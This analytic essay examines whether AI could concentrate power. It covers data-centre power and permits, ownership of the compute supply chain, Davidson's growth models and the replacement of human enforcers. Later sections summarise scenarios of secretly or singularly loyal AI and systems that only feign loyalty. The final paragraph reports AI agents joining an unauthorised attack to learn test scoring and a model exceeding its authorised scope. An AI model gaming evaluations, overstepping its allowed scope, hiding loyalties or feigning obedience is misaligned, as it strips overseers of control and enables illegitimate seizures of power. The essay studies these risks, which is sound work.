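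Developers lack a very large supply of electricity that is available soon in one place. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the world's largest operating AI data centre by power, at about 946 MW. By November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked it second, behind a site of about 1,037 MW that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI infers many of these figures from cooling equipment in satellite images, and about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Colossus 2 may still be the larger site.

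No company has had the largest computing site for long. Epoch AI finds that sites built by SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each held the record, and that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The five largest sites now planned or under construction belong to five different projects. They range from 1,531 to 2,263 MW, and all should be complete by the end of 2028.

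Developers who can't wait for a grid connection can generate their own electricity. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers more than 350 announced projects of over 100 MW, and finds that developers of the largest plan to build and run power plants separate from the grid. These plants usually burn gas. But three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines, and in 2025 customers were reserving them for delivery near the end of the decade. Smaller turbines and engines arrive sooner but cost more to run.

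A private power plant also needs environmental permits. At the first Colossus site in Memphis, xAI ran gas turbines before it had an air permit, which the county granted in July 2025 after months of protest. The company gained time by not waiting, but the county could have made the site much harder to run by refusing the permit.

Texas is a larger test. On 3 August 2026 its governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to join the state's grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The grid operator, ERCOT, delayed its first group study of large new customers (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Requests to connect had reached 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record demand.

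Much of that queue is speculative. Some developers ask for power at several sites and plan to use only one. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it put projects totalling 66.4 GW in its top category, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Those projects alone would draw almost three quarters of the grid's record demand.

On-site power let developers avoid the August pause, which covered only grid connections. On 21 September Abbott blocked this option too by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that campaigners found some construction permits still going through. The agency then suspended those permits and shut down its electronic filing system so that staff could check every application on paper.

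Data-center permits in Texas resumed on 16 November. The first went to a $24 billion SpaceX project at Starbase, according to a Politico report cited in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026). As of 28 November, there was no public sign that the pause on grid connections had ended. By then it had lasted almost 17 weeks, more than twice the median time a model has spent at the top of Epoch AI's capability index. A developer could lose its lead during a delay that long if all its new capacity were in Texas.

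But the pause did not stop everyone. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings of OpenAI's campus at Abilene came online around 1 November, though Oracle, which runs the site, had not confirmed it. Developers could also build in Indiana, Wisconsin, Louisiana or New Mexico, which have several of the largest sites. And whoever decides who gets electricity in Texas can be voted out. Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws.

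The more lasting change may be in the rules for connected sites. A 2025 Texas law requires large new customers to accept being cut off in an emergency. Regulators have also proposed a standard contract that would let ERCOT audit these customers and, in some circumstances, give their transmission capacity to someone else. These rules are meant to keep the power supply reliable and share the costs fairly, but a government that wanted to favour one developer could use them to slow down the others.

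### How much of the chain one firm can own

Companies have been buying or building neighbouring stages of production. Google has gone furthest, training its own models on chips it designs, in data centres it owns, and selling the results to billions of people. In December 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, agreed to buy Intersect, a developer of power plants and data centres, for $4.75 billion. But Google relies on TSMC to make its processors and on the memory companies for memory, so it would run short of new chips if either refused to sell.

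Google also gives up some of its advantage by supplying chips to a competitor. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs. A company that wanted to enclose the market would keep those chips for itself. But if Google did that, it would lose a great deal of revenue, and Anthropic could buy from Amazon or Nvidia instead.

SpaceX has merged with xAI, so one company now owns rockets, a satellite network, the two Colossus data centres and the Grok models. It presented the merger as a step towards data centres in orbit, where solar power is plentiful and there is no grid to join. If that worked, SpaceX would have an early claim on the nine extra orders of magnitude in the estimate for chip production. For now it depends on Nvidia's chips, and on Earth it needs permits like any other company.

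SpaceX's laboratory also had the least compute of the five in Epoch AI's estimates. The company has since expanded its data centres quickly, but it rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic now uses Colossus 1. Renting to rivals brings in money for more chips but also helps those rivals keep up.

SpaceX later bought Cursor, a popular tool for writing code with AI. In August 2026 OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models because of the sale, and proposed 12 November as the date. SpaceX had acquired the product and its customers, but the product still relied partly on a competitor's models. Cursor could replace OpenAI's models with Grok or another company's, though some users might leave.

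Nvidia started with chips and has moved towards users. The Next Web reported on 3 September that Nvidia had confirmed its purchase of Hugging Face, a site where developers publish and download AI models, for $12.93 billion. Nvidia promised to leave the site open. It could still make its own chips the easiest choice for the site's users, but it would gain little by blocking models, because developers could put copies elsewhere. The purchase does not reduce Nvidia's dependence on TSMC, because Nvidia still has no leading-edge factory of its own.

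OpenAI and Anthropic have strong models but rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, and both are reportedly interested in owning more hardware. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would design processors with the chip company Broadcom, enough to draw 10 GW of power. These would make it less dependent on Nvidia, but it would still depend on a manufacturer to produce them. OpenAI also committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Microsoft has a claim, as a customer, on power from a Texas plant that Chevron is building with no connection to the grid.

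| Firm | Stages it controls | Stages outside its control |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Models, chip design, data centres, some power development | Lithography, fabrication, memory, most grid power, permits |
| SpaceX | Models, data centres, rockets and satellites, Cursor | Most chip design, lithography, fabrication, memory, permits |
| Nvidia | Chip design, software for its chips, Hugging Face | Lithography, fabrication, memory, most data centres, power |
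| OpenAI | Models, consumer products, some chip design | Nearly everything from lithography to power |
| Anthropic | Models and business products | Nearly everything from lithography to power |

Contracts can give a company some of the benefits of ownership. A laboratory that has reserved a data centre for ten years can keep others from using it without owning the building. However, the laboratory's own access depends on the landlord and the landlord's government respecting the contract. If either breaks it, the laboratory can go to court, but its models in that data centre will be switched off in the meantime.

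### The hardest stage to add

No candidate for total enclosure controls everything it would need, and most lack secure access to advanced chip fabrication. Google has no factory that could make its processors. The American government could, in an emergency, take control of the models, chip designs and most of the data centres, but most of TSMC's advanced production is in Taiwan, and its Arizona plant depends on a supply chain that crosses the Pacific. China has its own factories and abundant power, but without EUV machines it struggles to make the best chips in large numbers. TSMC has the factories but lacks frontier models and an army.

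Lithography is an even narrower monopoly, but controlling it would be less useful. Someone who controlled ASML would have machines but nobody able to run them to TSMC's standard. Someone who controlled TSMC with its workforce intact could keep producing chips for some time on the machines already installed. Taking the factories by force might leave them idle, since they need experienced engineers, pure chemicals and a steady supply of foreign parts.

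Chip fabrication stops being the limit only if a software explosion can happen entirely on existing chips. In that case, the American government and the five companies that own 71% of the world's compute would together already have enough hardware. Foreign suppliers could refuse to sell more, but that would take months to have any effect. During those months, a single company would have no way to keep its government from taking over the data centres.

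## Could one country or company outgrow the rest of the world?

A government that took over its country's AI companies would still face other governments, which it might try to defeat or outproduce. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He concludes that it probably could, but only if it made a determined effort to keep its technology from spreading. He calls the essay speculative and tentative.

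Davidson deliberately leaves out the possibility that rivals would sabotage or attack the leader. A huge economy also would not by itself overcome nuclear deterrence. American output is already about 15 times Russia's, yet the United States cannot dictate to Russia.

### How a head start becomes a larger share

Growth has been roughly exponential in recent history, and two economies growing exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size. Growth is superexponential when the rate keeps rising, as it does for the two economies in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example.

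Davidson expects superexponential growth after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do both the cognitive and the physical work of people. Today a country can invest its income in more machines but not in more workers. With AGI it could build workers too, who would produce more income, which would pay for more workers. He illustrates the effect with the equation

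Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the time in years and k is the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment equals k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose, for illustration, that two blocs produce 60 and 40 units a year, that k is 0.001 per year, and that they neither trade nor copy from each other. The larger bloc starts out growing at 6% a year and the smaller at 4%.

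| Years | Output of larger bloc | Output of smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller bloc almost triples its output in this time but still ends up with 2% of the total. Two months later, the larger bloc's output becomes infinite under the equation. Infinite output is impossible, so the equation must fail before then, and it can't be used to predict what happens afterwards.

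Both blocs follow the same path, with the smaller one always eight years and four months behind. If they eventually ran into the same physical limit, their shares would become equal once the smaller bloc reached it. The larger bloc can dominate permanently only if it uses its head start to do something its rival cannot undo.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson first considers the objection that countries trade, so the economy that matters is the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it cut itself off while the other countries kept trading with one another, they would grow faster than it did. With the same equation and k, the American share would fall from 25% to 10% in ten years. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can gain by going alone. With less than half, it would also be in a weak position to demand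 better terms of trade, because it would lose more than its partners if the talks failed.

Davidson thinks AI could raise one country's share of world output above half. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 70% of the total, and the same relative growth would bring China to two-thirds. Britain's example shows that an early industrial power can grow much faster than its neighbours, but it is weak evidence that one could reach a majority, because Britain started from a tiny share, ended far below half, and took four centuries.

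An alliance could start with a majority of the world's output. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of it, but their share would drop below half if Australia alone left.

No country makes everything it needs, least of all advanced chips. Davidson imagines that the United States already produces more than half of the world's output and then ends all foreign trade, which cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The United States would still produce more than half of the total, so it could still outgrow the others. Merely threatening to end trade might get it a favourable trade deal, or it could withdraw from trade gradually without its output ever falling.

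Voters might not accept such a loss, but the economy would recover quickly if growth was already very fast. An economy growing at 3% a year needs 37 years to recover from a fall to a third of its size, while one that doubles every year needs about 19 months. Davidson is therefore not persuaded by this objection. But his example assumes that everyone loses equally. A leader without lithography machines or memory chips might lose far more than the countries that make them, and could fall below half as soon as trade stopped.

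### Copying the leader

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Other countries can copy technology that the leading country has to discover, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the late 20th century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly on American training methods. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph showing how performance rose with computing time. Davidson thinks the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Customers can also train their own models on the answers of a model they rent, and engineers can take apart a robot they have bought.

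The leader's companies would spread much of the technology by selling it. Suppose American AI systems teach workers in a German factory to build better robots. The American company earns a fee and the German company gets the robots. Other German companies also learn from the factory, and its robots can build the next generation of robots in Germany. The deal makes the United States richer but reduces its share of future world output.

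The American government would have to forbid many profitable sales to prevent this, and would risk losing the customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, because most of the world's workers and factories are already there.

England tried to stop its technology from spreading abroad during the Industrial Revolution, as Erdil and Besiroglu recount in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). It banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad anyway, and skilled workers left secretly. The government repealed the bans once it was clear they had failed.

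Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project doubts that such precedents apply. He replied to Davidson that people leak, spy and copy at a human pace. If the leader's industry advanced 100 times faster than normal, its products would be obsolete before foreign engineers worked out how to make them. Automation would also reduce leaks, since a laboratory staffed by AI systems has no employees for a rival to hire or bribe.

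Davidson agreed that there would be less spying, but he thought sales and publications spread more technology than spies do, and that other countries would also have AI systems to help them copy. Kokotajlo answered that systems six months behind would be far too slow during an intelligence explosion. Davidson accepted this as plausible, but only until software progress ran out. The followers could then get AI about as good as the leader's, and they would have time to catch up if the leader still needed many years to build its new industry.

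The disagreement therefore depends largely on how fast factories can multiply once software stops improving quickly. New chip factories take years to build, which supports Davidson's view. Kokotajlo thinks it is at least possible that superintelligent systems would find a much faster way to manufacture things, and nobody can rule that out from experience with human engineers.

### Who would make the effort

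A country that wanted to block diffusion would have to act as a single unit, and the United States currently does not. Its companies compete for foreign customers, and many of its citizens would object to making everyone poorer, including themselves, to dominate other democracies.

A coup against the leading country's constitutional government could remove these obstacles. Davidson points out that a small group that had seized power and ran the country through obedient AI systems could forbid any sale that would help foreigners catch up. The country might then come to dominate others without attacking them.

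Davidson thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. China and its partners could do the same if they were ahead. But his last objection, about precedent, applies to such an alliance. If 51 of 100 equal partners can join together and leave 49 behind, then 26 of those 51 can do the same to the other 25, and anyone who foresees this may prefer not to start excluding others.

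The alliance with 50.5% of world output would face this danger. Once it had outgrown everyone else, the United States and Australia would together have more than half of the alliance's output and could drop the other members. Davidson answers that a common ideology might hold an alliance together, or that AI might help its members make binding promises. A single country faces less of this danger because its government can stop a region or industry from breaking away, but it would have more trouble reaching a majority of world output in the first place.

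### Unclaimed resources in space

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that collected the rest could in principle increase its output about a billionfold, if it did not run out of materials first. Davidson argues that a leader could use a temporary advantage to claim most of the solar system without taking anything that belonged to others.

This could make a temporary lead permanent. In the example of the two blocs, the smaller one catches up because both face the same limit. If the larger bloc claims 98% of the solar system while it has 98% of world output, the two no longer face the same limit, and the smaller bloc will stay at 2% even after it has copied every technology.

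It is less clear whether space could help a country become dominant to begin with. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if others understood the stakes and hurried to claim their own. It would get more if whoever arrived first could keep everyone else out. Davidson thinks that is plausible but does not try to settle the question.

### Could one company do it?

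In an appendix, Davidson finds it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might automate AI research before anyone else and then use its better software to buy up most of the world's compute. Since AI systems would soon do far more thinking than people, the company would control nearly all cognitive labour.

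It would also need more machines, buildings and other physical capital than everyone else combined. Davidson puts the world's total at about $400 trillion, which is far too much to buy, so the company would have to build factories and robots that build more factories and robots. If it started with $1 trillion worth and that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months.

He estimates a doubling time of about a year just after AGI. At that rate, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months, and would need more than eight years to reach $400 trillion even if the rest of the world did not grow. Its government and rivals would have years to stop it.

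Davidson later added that a company might not start building on a large scale until its software had improved far beyond AGI. Its robots might then multiply much faster, and he now considers the scenario more plausible than he first did. A company has one advantage over a country in that its managers decide what it sells, so it can refuse any deal that would help competitors.

### Would growth be fast enough?

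All these routes to dominance depend on extraordinary growth. Davidson calculates that an economy 50% larger than its rival is 14 years ahead if both are growing at 3% a year. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large as its rival. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

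Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as more than 30% a year. They argue that standard economic models predict such growth if AI can replace people in most or all tasks, because labour is the one major input that investment cannot currently increase. They estimate that the computing needed to do one person's work might cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that saved a fifth of its income could grow by more than 30% a year even without new technology. If the human brain does ten times as much computation as they assume, growth that fast looks unlikely at the hardware prices they used.

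They consider nine objections, including regulation and shortages of land or energy, and judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. But because several could still apply, they think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI automates nearly everything.

Erdil and Besiroglu's model also suggests that growth could accelerate much less than in Davidson's equation. They make the yearly increase in output, Y, proportional to Y^c, where c measures returns to scale, and growth accelerates when c is above one. Their figures for research and production suggest that c is about 1.3, while Davidson's equation has c = 2. If the larger of the two blocs again starts at 6% growth but c is 1.3, it has about 64% of output after 16.5 years instead of 98%, and does not reach 98% until about year 52. That gives the smaller bloc an extra 36 years to copy, find allies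 or interfere.

The economist Benjamin Jones, reviewing a report by Davidson in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, calls growth of 30% "very unlikely", mainly because when one activity improves, others still limit growth. American farmers have become so productive that agriculture has shrunk from about half of the economy to a couple of per cent. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster. Research has similar bottlenecks. An AI system might produce a brilliant theory of physics, but the machine needed to test it could take years to build.

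Jones and Davidson disagreed about how much these bottlenecks matter. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson got a fourfold increase in output because he assumed that plentiful goods could more easily replace scarce ones. Spread over ten years, Jones's figure would add about 4% a year to growth and Davidson's about 15%.

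Estimates by another economist, Charles Jones, are closer to the lower figure. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports his calculation that replacing all cognitive labour would raise American output by 19% and free software would raise it by about 2%.

Bottlenecks would hinder a country trying to outgrow the world even more than they would hinder growth in general. If AI made thinking very cheap, the country that supplied it might earn a shrinking share of the world's income, while the owners of land, minerals and factories earned more. To outgrow the rest of the world, the country would have to use its AI to take over those scarce assets as well. Bottlenecks protect other countries less from being attacked than from being outgrown. As Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), someone with an AI that was superhuman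 only at writing software could still hack the financial system.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, 2026) simulates how quickly the bottlenecks might disappear. In its model every task is essential, so total output is limited by the last task even if the output of all the others is infinite. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until about 2060. The draft is preliminary, and its historical data come from asking an AI research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each year.

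Other recent estimates are just as far apart. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) assumes that AI agents can fully replace workers and work safely. The simulated economies grow by an average of 5.8% a year from 2025 to 2045, compared with 2.0% if AI remains a tool, and a few grow explosively. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a newer model by Davidson and others in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

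The next table shows what such rates would mean for Davidson's leader, which starts with 60% of two blocs' combined output and stays 14 years ahead. The calculations assume that neither bloc learns from the other.

| Average growth over those 14 years | Comparable case | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | World growth today | 60% |
| 5.8% | Sytsma's average with AI agents | 69% |
| 10% | China during its fastest decades | 79% |
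| 30% | Threshold for explosive growth | 98% |
| 41% | Output doubles every two years | Over 99% |

Growth of 5.8% would transform living standards, but the follower would still have almost a third of total output. To dominate peacefully, the leader would therefore have to grow much faster than anything in Sytsma's average case and also keep its technology from spreading.

Countries might also grow at very different rates because some reject the technology. Benjamin Jones expects people who would lose from rapid change, such as pilots and aircraft owners, to resist it, and he thinks governments would often side with them. Davidson replied that if just one region let AI and robots take over its economy, it would come to dominate world output unless the others followed. A country with a quarter of the world's output that grew at 30% a year while everyone else grew at 3% would produce half of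 the total in less than five years and 90% in about 14. The other countries could stop falling behind by allowing the same machines, unless the leader refused to sell them.

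## Can machines replace the people who enforce a ruler's orders?

A ruler whose country produced most of the world's output would still depend on people at home. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay or leak orders, and workers can strike. If machines did all these jobs, the ruler would need almost nobody's consent. Machines already do some police and military work, mostly surveillance and targeting, but people still operate, repair and supply them. No developer can yet guarantee whom an advanced AI system will obey.

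### Why rulers need people

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building while thousands of supporters gathered outside. The plotters formally commanded millions of soldiers and needed only a few hundred to storm the building, but officers of elite units, including the KGB's own Alpha group, would not carry out the planned assault. The coup collapsed on its third day.

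Refusal does not always work. Two years earlier, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The leadership removed him and later imprisoned him, and his troops went in under other officers. A ruler can replace one reluctant general, but he is in trouble when so many refuse that the rest begin to doubt he will win.

Selectorate theory describes how many people a ruler has to keep satisfied. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the selectorate, of size S, as everyone who has an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Leaders with a large coalition put more effort into good public policy, while those with a small one concentrate on private rewards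 for their supporters.

A simple version of the theory shows what loyalty costs. Suppose a government has revenue R, and a challenger promises to divide all of it among a new winning coalition. A supporter who defects has a W/S chance of a place in that coalition, and the place is worth R/W. The expected gain from defecting is therefore

(W/S) × (R/W) = R/S.

The leader has to pay each of the W supporters at least that much and can keep the rest. With revenue of $1 billion, a selectorate of 100,000 and a coalition of 1,000, each supporter gets $10,000 and the leader keeps $990 million. If machines replaced 900 of the supporters, the leader would save only another $9 million. Automation would therefore add little to a dictator's income, but it would leave 100 people who could remove him instead of 1,000. The theory does not cover a ruler who needs nobody, because it assumes every leader has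 a coalition to satisfy.

Critics doubt that the theory fits dictatorships well. *Power Tool or Dull Blade* questions whether its two main concepts are useful where formal rules for choosing a leader are missing or don't matter. The political scientist Jessica Weeks has objected that the people around a dictator often have power of their own, based on seniority or competence, and need not fall with him. Automation would weaken that independence. A general's seniority matters because soldiers follow him, and it would matter little in an army of robots that obeyed only the ruler.

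Leaders also have to prevent revolutions by people outside the coalition. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe two ways to do this. A leader can provide more public goods to buy off potential rebels, or restrict the ones that help rebels organise, such as a free press and freedom of assembly. A ruler with a dependable machine army would have less need to buy anyone off.

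### Three ways to make machines serve one person

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a state, even an established democracy. It considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as strategy and weapons design, and that can control robots able to do a soldier's job. No system in 2025 came close to these capabilities, but according to the paper, many researchers and industry leaders thought they might plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

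An AI workforce has singular loyalty if it obeys one person or small group over the law and institutions. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, a country buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders without specifying which takes priority, so the robots carry out some of his illegal orders. In another example, a popular president installs AI systems throughout the government with minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, and he replaces them with more AI systems.

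Secret loyalty is harder to see, and Forethought expects it to become easier to build in once AI has replaced the company staff who might have noticed. An army could test its robots thoroughly and still miss it, because someone might have tampered much earlier with the company's internal research systems, which then helped design the robots.

Exclusive access means that a few people can use AI far more capable than anyone else's. This is dangerous even where the army has no robots, because those few could outplan their opponents or break into their communications. If many people had equally capable systems, they could keep one another in check. Companies already limit their strongest hacking models, which protects the public from criminals but also brings exclusive access somewhat closer.

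Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access to the best AI each make the others easier to achieve. A chief executive whose AI researchers openly obey him can order them to make later systems secretly loyal. If he alone has the best research AI, outside auditors will struggle to find what it has hidden. Secretly loyal systems can then give him exclusive access by doing their best work only for him and misleading his opponents. Estimating a small probability for each and multiplying them as if they were independent would therefore be a mistake.

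More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Coups often succeed because everyone comes to believe they have already succeeded. In 1991, Soviet officers could find out from one another who was refusing orders. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could tell all of them at once that resistance was pointless.

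AI might also help a leader who never stages a coup. Governments rarely have enough staff to use all their legal powers. With cheap AI labour, a president could search every opponent's tax records, permits and old messages for an offence, while leaving his friends alone. Forethought adds that a government which collected most of its revenue from AI companies would depend less on its citizens' prosperity, as some governments with large oil revenues do.

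These scenarios describe how a coup could happen but are not evidence that one will. Singular loyalty and secret loyalty lead to a coup mainly where governments have already given machines real power, and the amount they have given differs greatly between surveillance, armed force and administration.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of AI and political control. It combines news records of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts, including 28,023 that police and other security bodies awarded to facial-recognition companies.

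They first asked whether local authorities bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Authorities in places with more unrest might have bought more anyway, for example because their economies were growing quickly, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the part of the unrest they could predict from local weather and whether there were protests elsewhere in the country. The effect was larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

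It is harder to tell whether the technology works. Places that expect trouble buy more of it, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues looked at three-month periods when the weather made unrest more likely, and compared prefectures that had bought different amounts of AI beforehand. One standard deviation more AI reduced the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter. Where authorities had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies, which suggests that the result is not just a sign of well-run local government. But the estimate of a quarter is only marginally significant in two of the study's four versions, and the authorities did not choose at random how much AI to buy.

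The technology changed police work but did not replace the police. A year after buying it, forces hired fewer new officers, and more of the new hires worked at desks instead of on patrol. People still had to interpret what the software found and decide what to do about it.

The same study contains a small, real-world example of the enforcement loop. Companies that won a security contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, and many of these were for commercial customers. They also became three times as likely to start exporting, though from a low base, with only 176 export deals found among 7,837 companies. Spending on repression therefore funded better AI, which made repression more effective. However, Beraja and colleagues do not think that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on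 repression.

Pei, in *The Sentinel State*, describes Chinese surveillance as above all labour-intensive. According to Publishers Weekly's review, the party reaches into businesses, universities and neighbourhood associations, recruits millions of secret informants, and sends people to knock on doors and intimidate residents. Cheung (2024), who interviewed Pei, writes that, in Pei's view, authoritarian rule in China relies less on facial recognition and satellite tracking than on this human network.

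Both accounts can be right. A camera can identify someone who attends a protest, but an informant may hear about the protest while people are still planning it, and a visitor at the door makes the threat personal. Language models that read private messages in bulk might take over some of the informant's work. The data in *AI-tocracy* end too early to test this.

Democracies are buying similar tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and notes that multiple American police departments have used software to predict crime. The paper claims that AI extends the reach of authoritarian practices and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable, but not that AI creates those practices. The predictions still go to officers, who can ignore them. A holder who needed to watch only for dangerous weapons and large rivals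 could manage with much less surveillance than China's, but would still need people or machines to respond.

### Weapons, robots and offices

Weapons that select their own targets are older than modern AI. Israel's Harpy, a drone developed around 1990, circles over an area and dives into any enemy radar it detects, without a person approving each attack. Naval guns such as the American Phalanx can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. These weapons work because a radar signal or a fast missile is easy to recognise. It is much harder for a machine to tell a soldier from a civilian, or a man reaching for a gun from a man reaching for a phone.

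The war in Ukraine has made small drones far more important. If jamming cuts the radio link, some can continue towards a target their operator has already chosen. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported that it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi using only drones and ground robots. People still controlled the machines from a distance, and others had to load, transport and repair them.

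American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, but a 2023 Defense Department directive requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Forethought observes that today's military AI systems are built to follow instructions, and that their operators are responsible for obeying the law. This arrangement is reasonable as long as there is an operator, but if an army removes the operator and changes nothing else, nobody is left to refuse an illegal order.

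Police robots are much less capable. In 2016 Dallas police used a remote-controlled robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had shot several officers. In 2023 New York police tested a wheeled patrol robot in the Times Square subway station. It could not use the stairs, officers had to accompany it, and the police withdrew it after a few months.

A machine can kill someone more easily than it can arrest him, because an arrest involves getting through a door, searching a flat and leading a frightened person away unharmed. A ruler with armed drones but no capable robots could therefore terrorise a city but not police it in the ordinary way. Cheaper robots could make ordinary policing possible. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate and might eventually cost less than $1, though matching people at all physical tasks would require significant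 technical progress.

Offices are easier to automate because the work already happens on computers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that automated administration removes human discretion from government. Australia's Robodebt scheme did this with very simple software. It took welfare recipients' yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and demanded money back from those who seemed to have earned too much while claiming benefits. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in six months and claimed benefits for the other six, when she had no income. The calculation treated her as having earned $1,000 every fortnight all year, so she appeared to owe money. An official who looked at her file would probably have seen the mistake, but the scheme had removed most of these checks.

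In 2019 the government conceded in court that this kind of debt had no legal basis, and in 2020 it agreed to repay A$721 million. The case shows that a government can remove its officials' discretion long before machines are as clever as the officials. Lawyers, journalists and judges helped to end the scheme, which also shows the value of institutions that still had people in them.

Even a highly automated force would need some people, and each of them might become more important. Fifty deserters hardly matter in an army of 10,000. If drones replaced that army and 200 technicians maintained them, a walkout by 50 technicians could ground much of the fleet. But 200 people are easier to watch and bribe than 10,000. A dictator with annual revenue of $1 billion could pay each technician $1 million a year and still keep 80% of the revenue. Partial automation therefore gives a few technicians the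 power to refuse that soldiers once had, and this is a strong check on the ruler only if the technicians are willing to give up a great deal.

### Would the machines obey?

The argument so far depends on a ruler's machines doing what he wants. Researchers call the problem of making AI systems pursue the intended goals alignment, and nobody has solved it for very capable systems. If a ruler replaces his soldiers with systems that have their own aims, he may lose power himself. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, for example, officials go on approving decisions that an AI system has really made.

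Forethought argues that a coup is possible whether or not alignment succeeds. If developers learn to control what AI systems want, somebody can align them to himself instead of to the law or the public. If alignment fails and nobody notices, a would-be ruler might stage a coup with systems that only pretend to be loyal, and it could work until the systems took power from him. An attempt is less likely if the systems are obviously unreliable, because few people would stake their lives on an army they knew to be disobedient.

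This is a good argument against treating alignment as a complete defence, but it does not show that the danger is equally great in each case. A would-be ruler who distrusts his machines has a strong reason to wait, and each example of disobedience he sees should make him distrust them more.

METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the unauthorised attack, and that their actions seemed aimed mainly at working out how the test was scored. Later that year, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

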